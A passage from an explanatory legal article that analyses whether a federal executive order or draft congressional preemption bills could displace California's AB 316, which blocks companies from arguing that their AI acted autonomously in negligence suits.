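Valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, a principle called preemption. On 11 December 2025, two months after Newsom signed AB 316, President Donald Trump issued an executive order against state AI regulation. It directed the US attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify burdensome ones. It also threatened some states' broadband funding.

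An executive order cannot repeal a state statute. The task force would have to persuade a judge that AB 316 violates the Constitution or conflicts with an existing federal law. That would be hard, because AB 316 does not regulate how companies build their models or what the models may output, and it treats Californian and out-of-state defendants alike. No federal statute gives companies an autonomy defense that AB 316 could conflict with.

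The order also leaves ordinary tort suits unaffected. The lawyer Lena Kempe argues in Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* (2026) that the order does not exempt companies from liability, because courts are already applying established liability rules to AI. This argument is stronger for negligence claims than for AB 316, which is a special rule for AI.

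### Preemption bills in Congress

Congress could displace AB 316. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would override some state AI laws for three years. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes these as laws "related to AI development".

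Wording like that could block AB 316 for developers but not for those who only use AI. A developer would argue that the wording covers AB 316 because the law names those who "developed" an AI. The neighbor would answer that AB 316 regulates what people may argue in lawsuits, not how companies develop AI. If the developer won, it could raise the autonomy defense for three years, while the warehouse operator, which only used the agent, still could not.

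Senate negotiators want to go further with a draft bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). A federal duty of care would not by itself help the neighbor, because the developer in her case was careful. Congress has passed neither proposal. At the end of September, executives of leading AI companies met Trump to endorse an approach that favors industry self-regulation, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).

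If Congress limits state AI regulation, whether AB 316 remains in force may depend on an exception for general laws. In 2025 the House passed a bill with a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, but the Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. The moratorium expressly covered civil liability, with an exception for general laws that treat AI like comparable technology. A similar exception would preserve section 1714, California's basic rule on negligence. A company could argue that the exception does not cover section 1714.46, which AB 316 added, because that section specifically mentions AI. Plaintiffs could cite the Children's Advocacy Institute's statement that AB 316 treats AI like every other machine.

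If Congress overrode AB 316, a company would still have to persuade a court to accept an autonomy defense under California's general tort law. The claim that an AI is a separate legal actor would probably still fail. But a careless developer could again argue that its AI's act was a superseding cause, even if courts had by then adopted the broad reading of AB 316.
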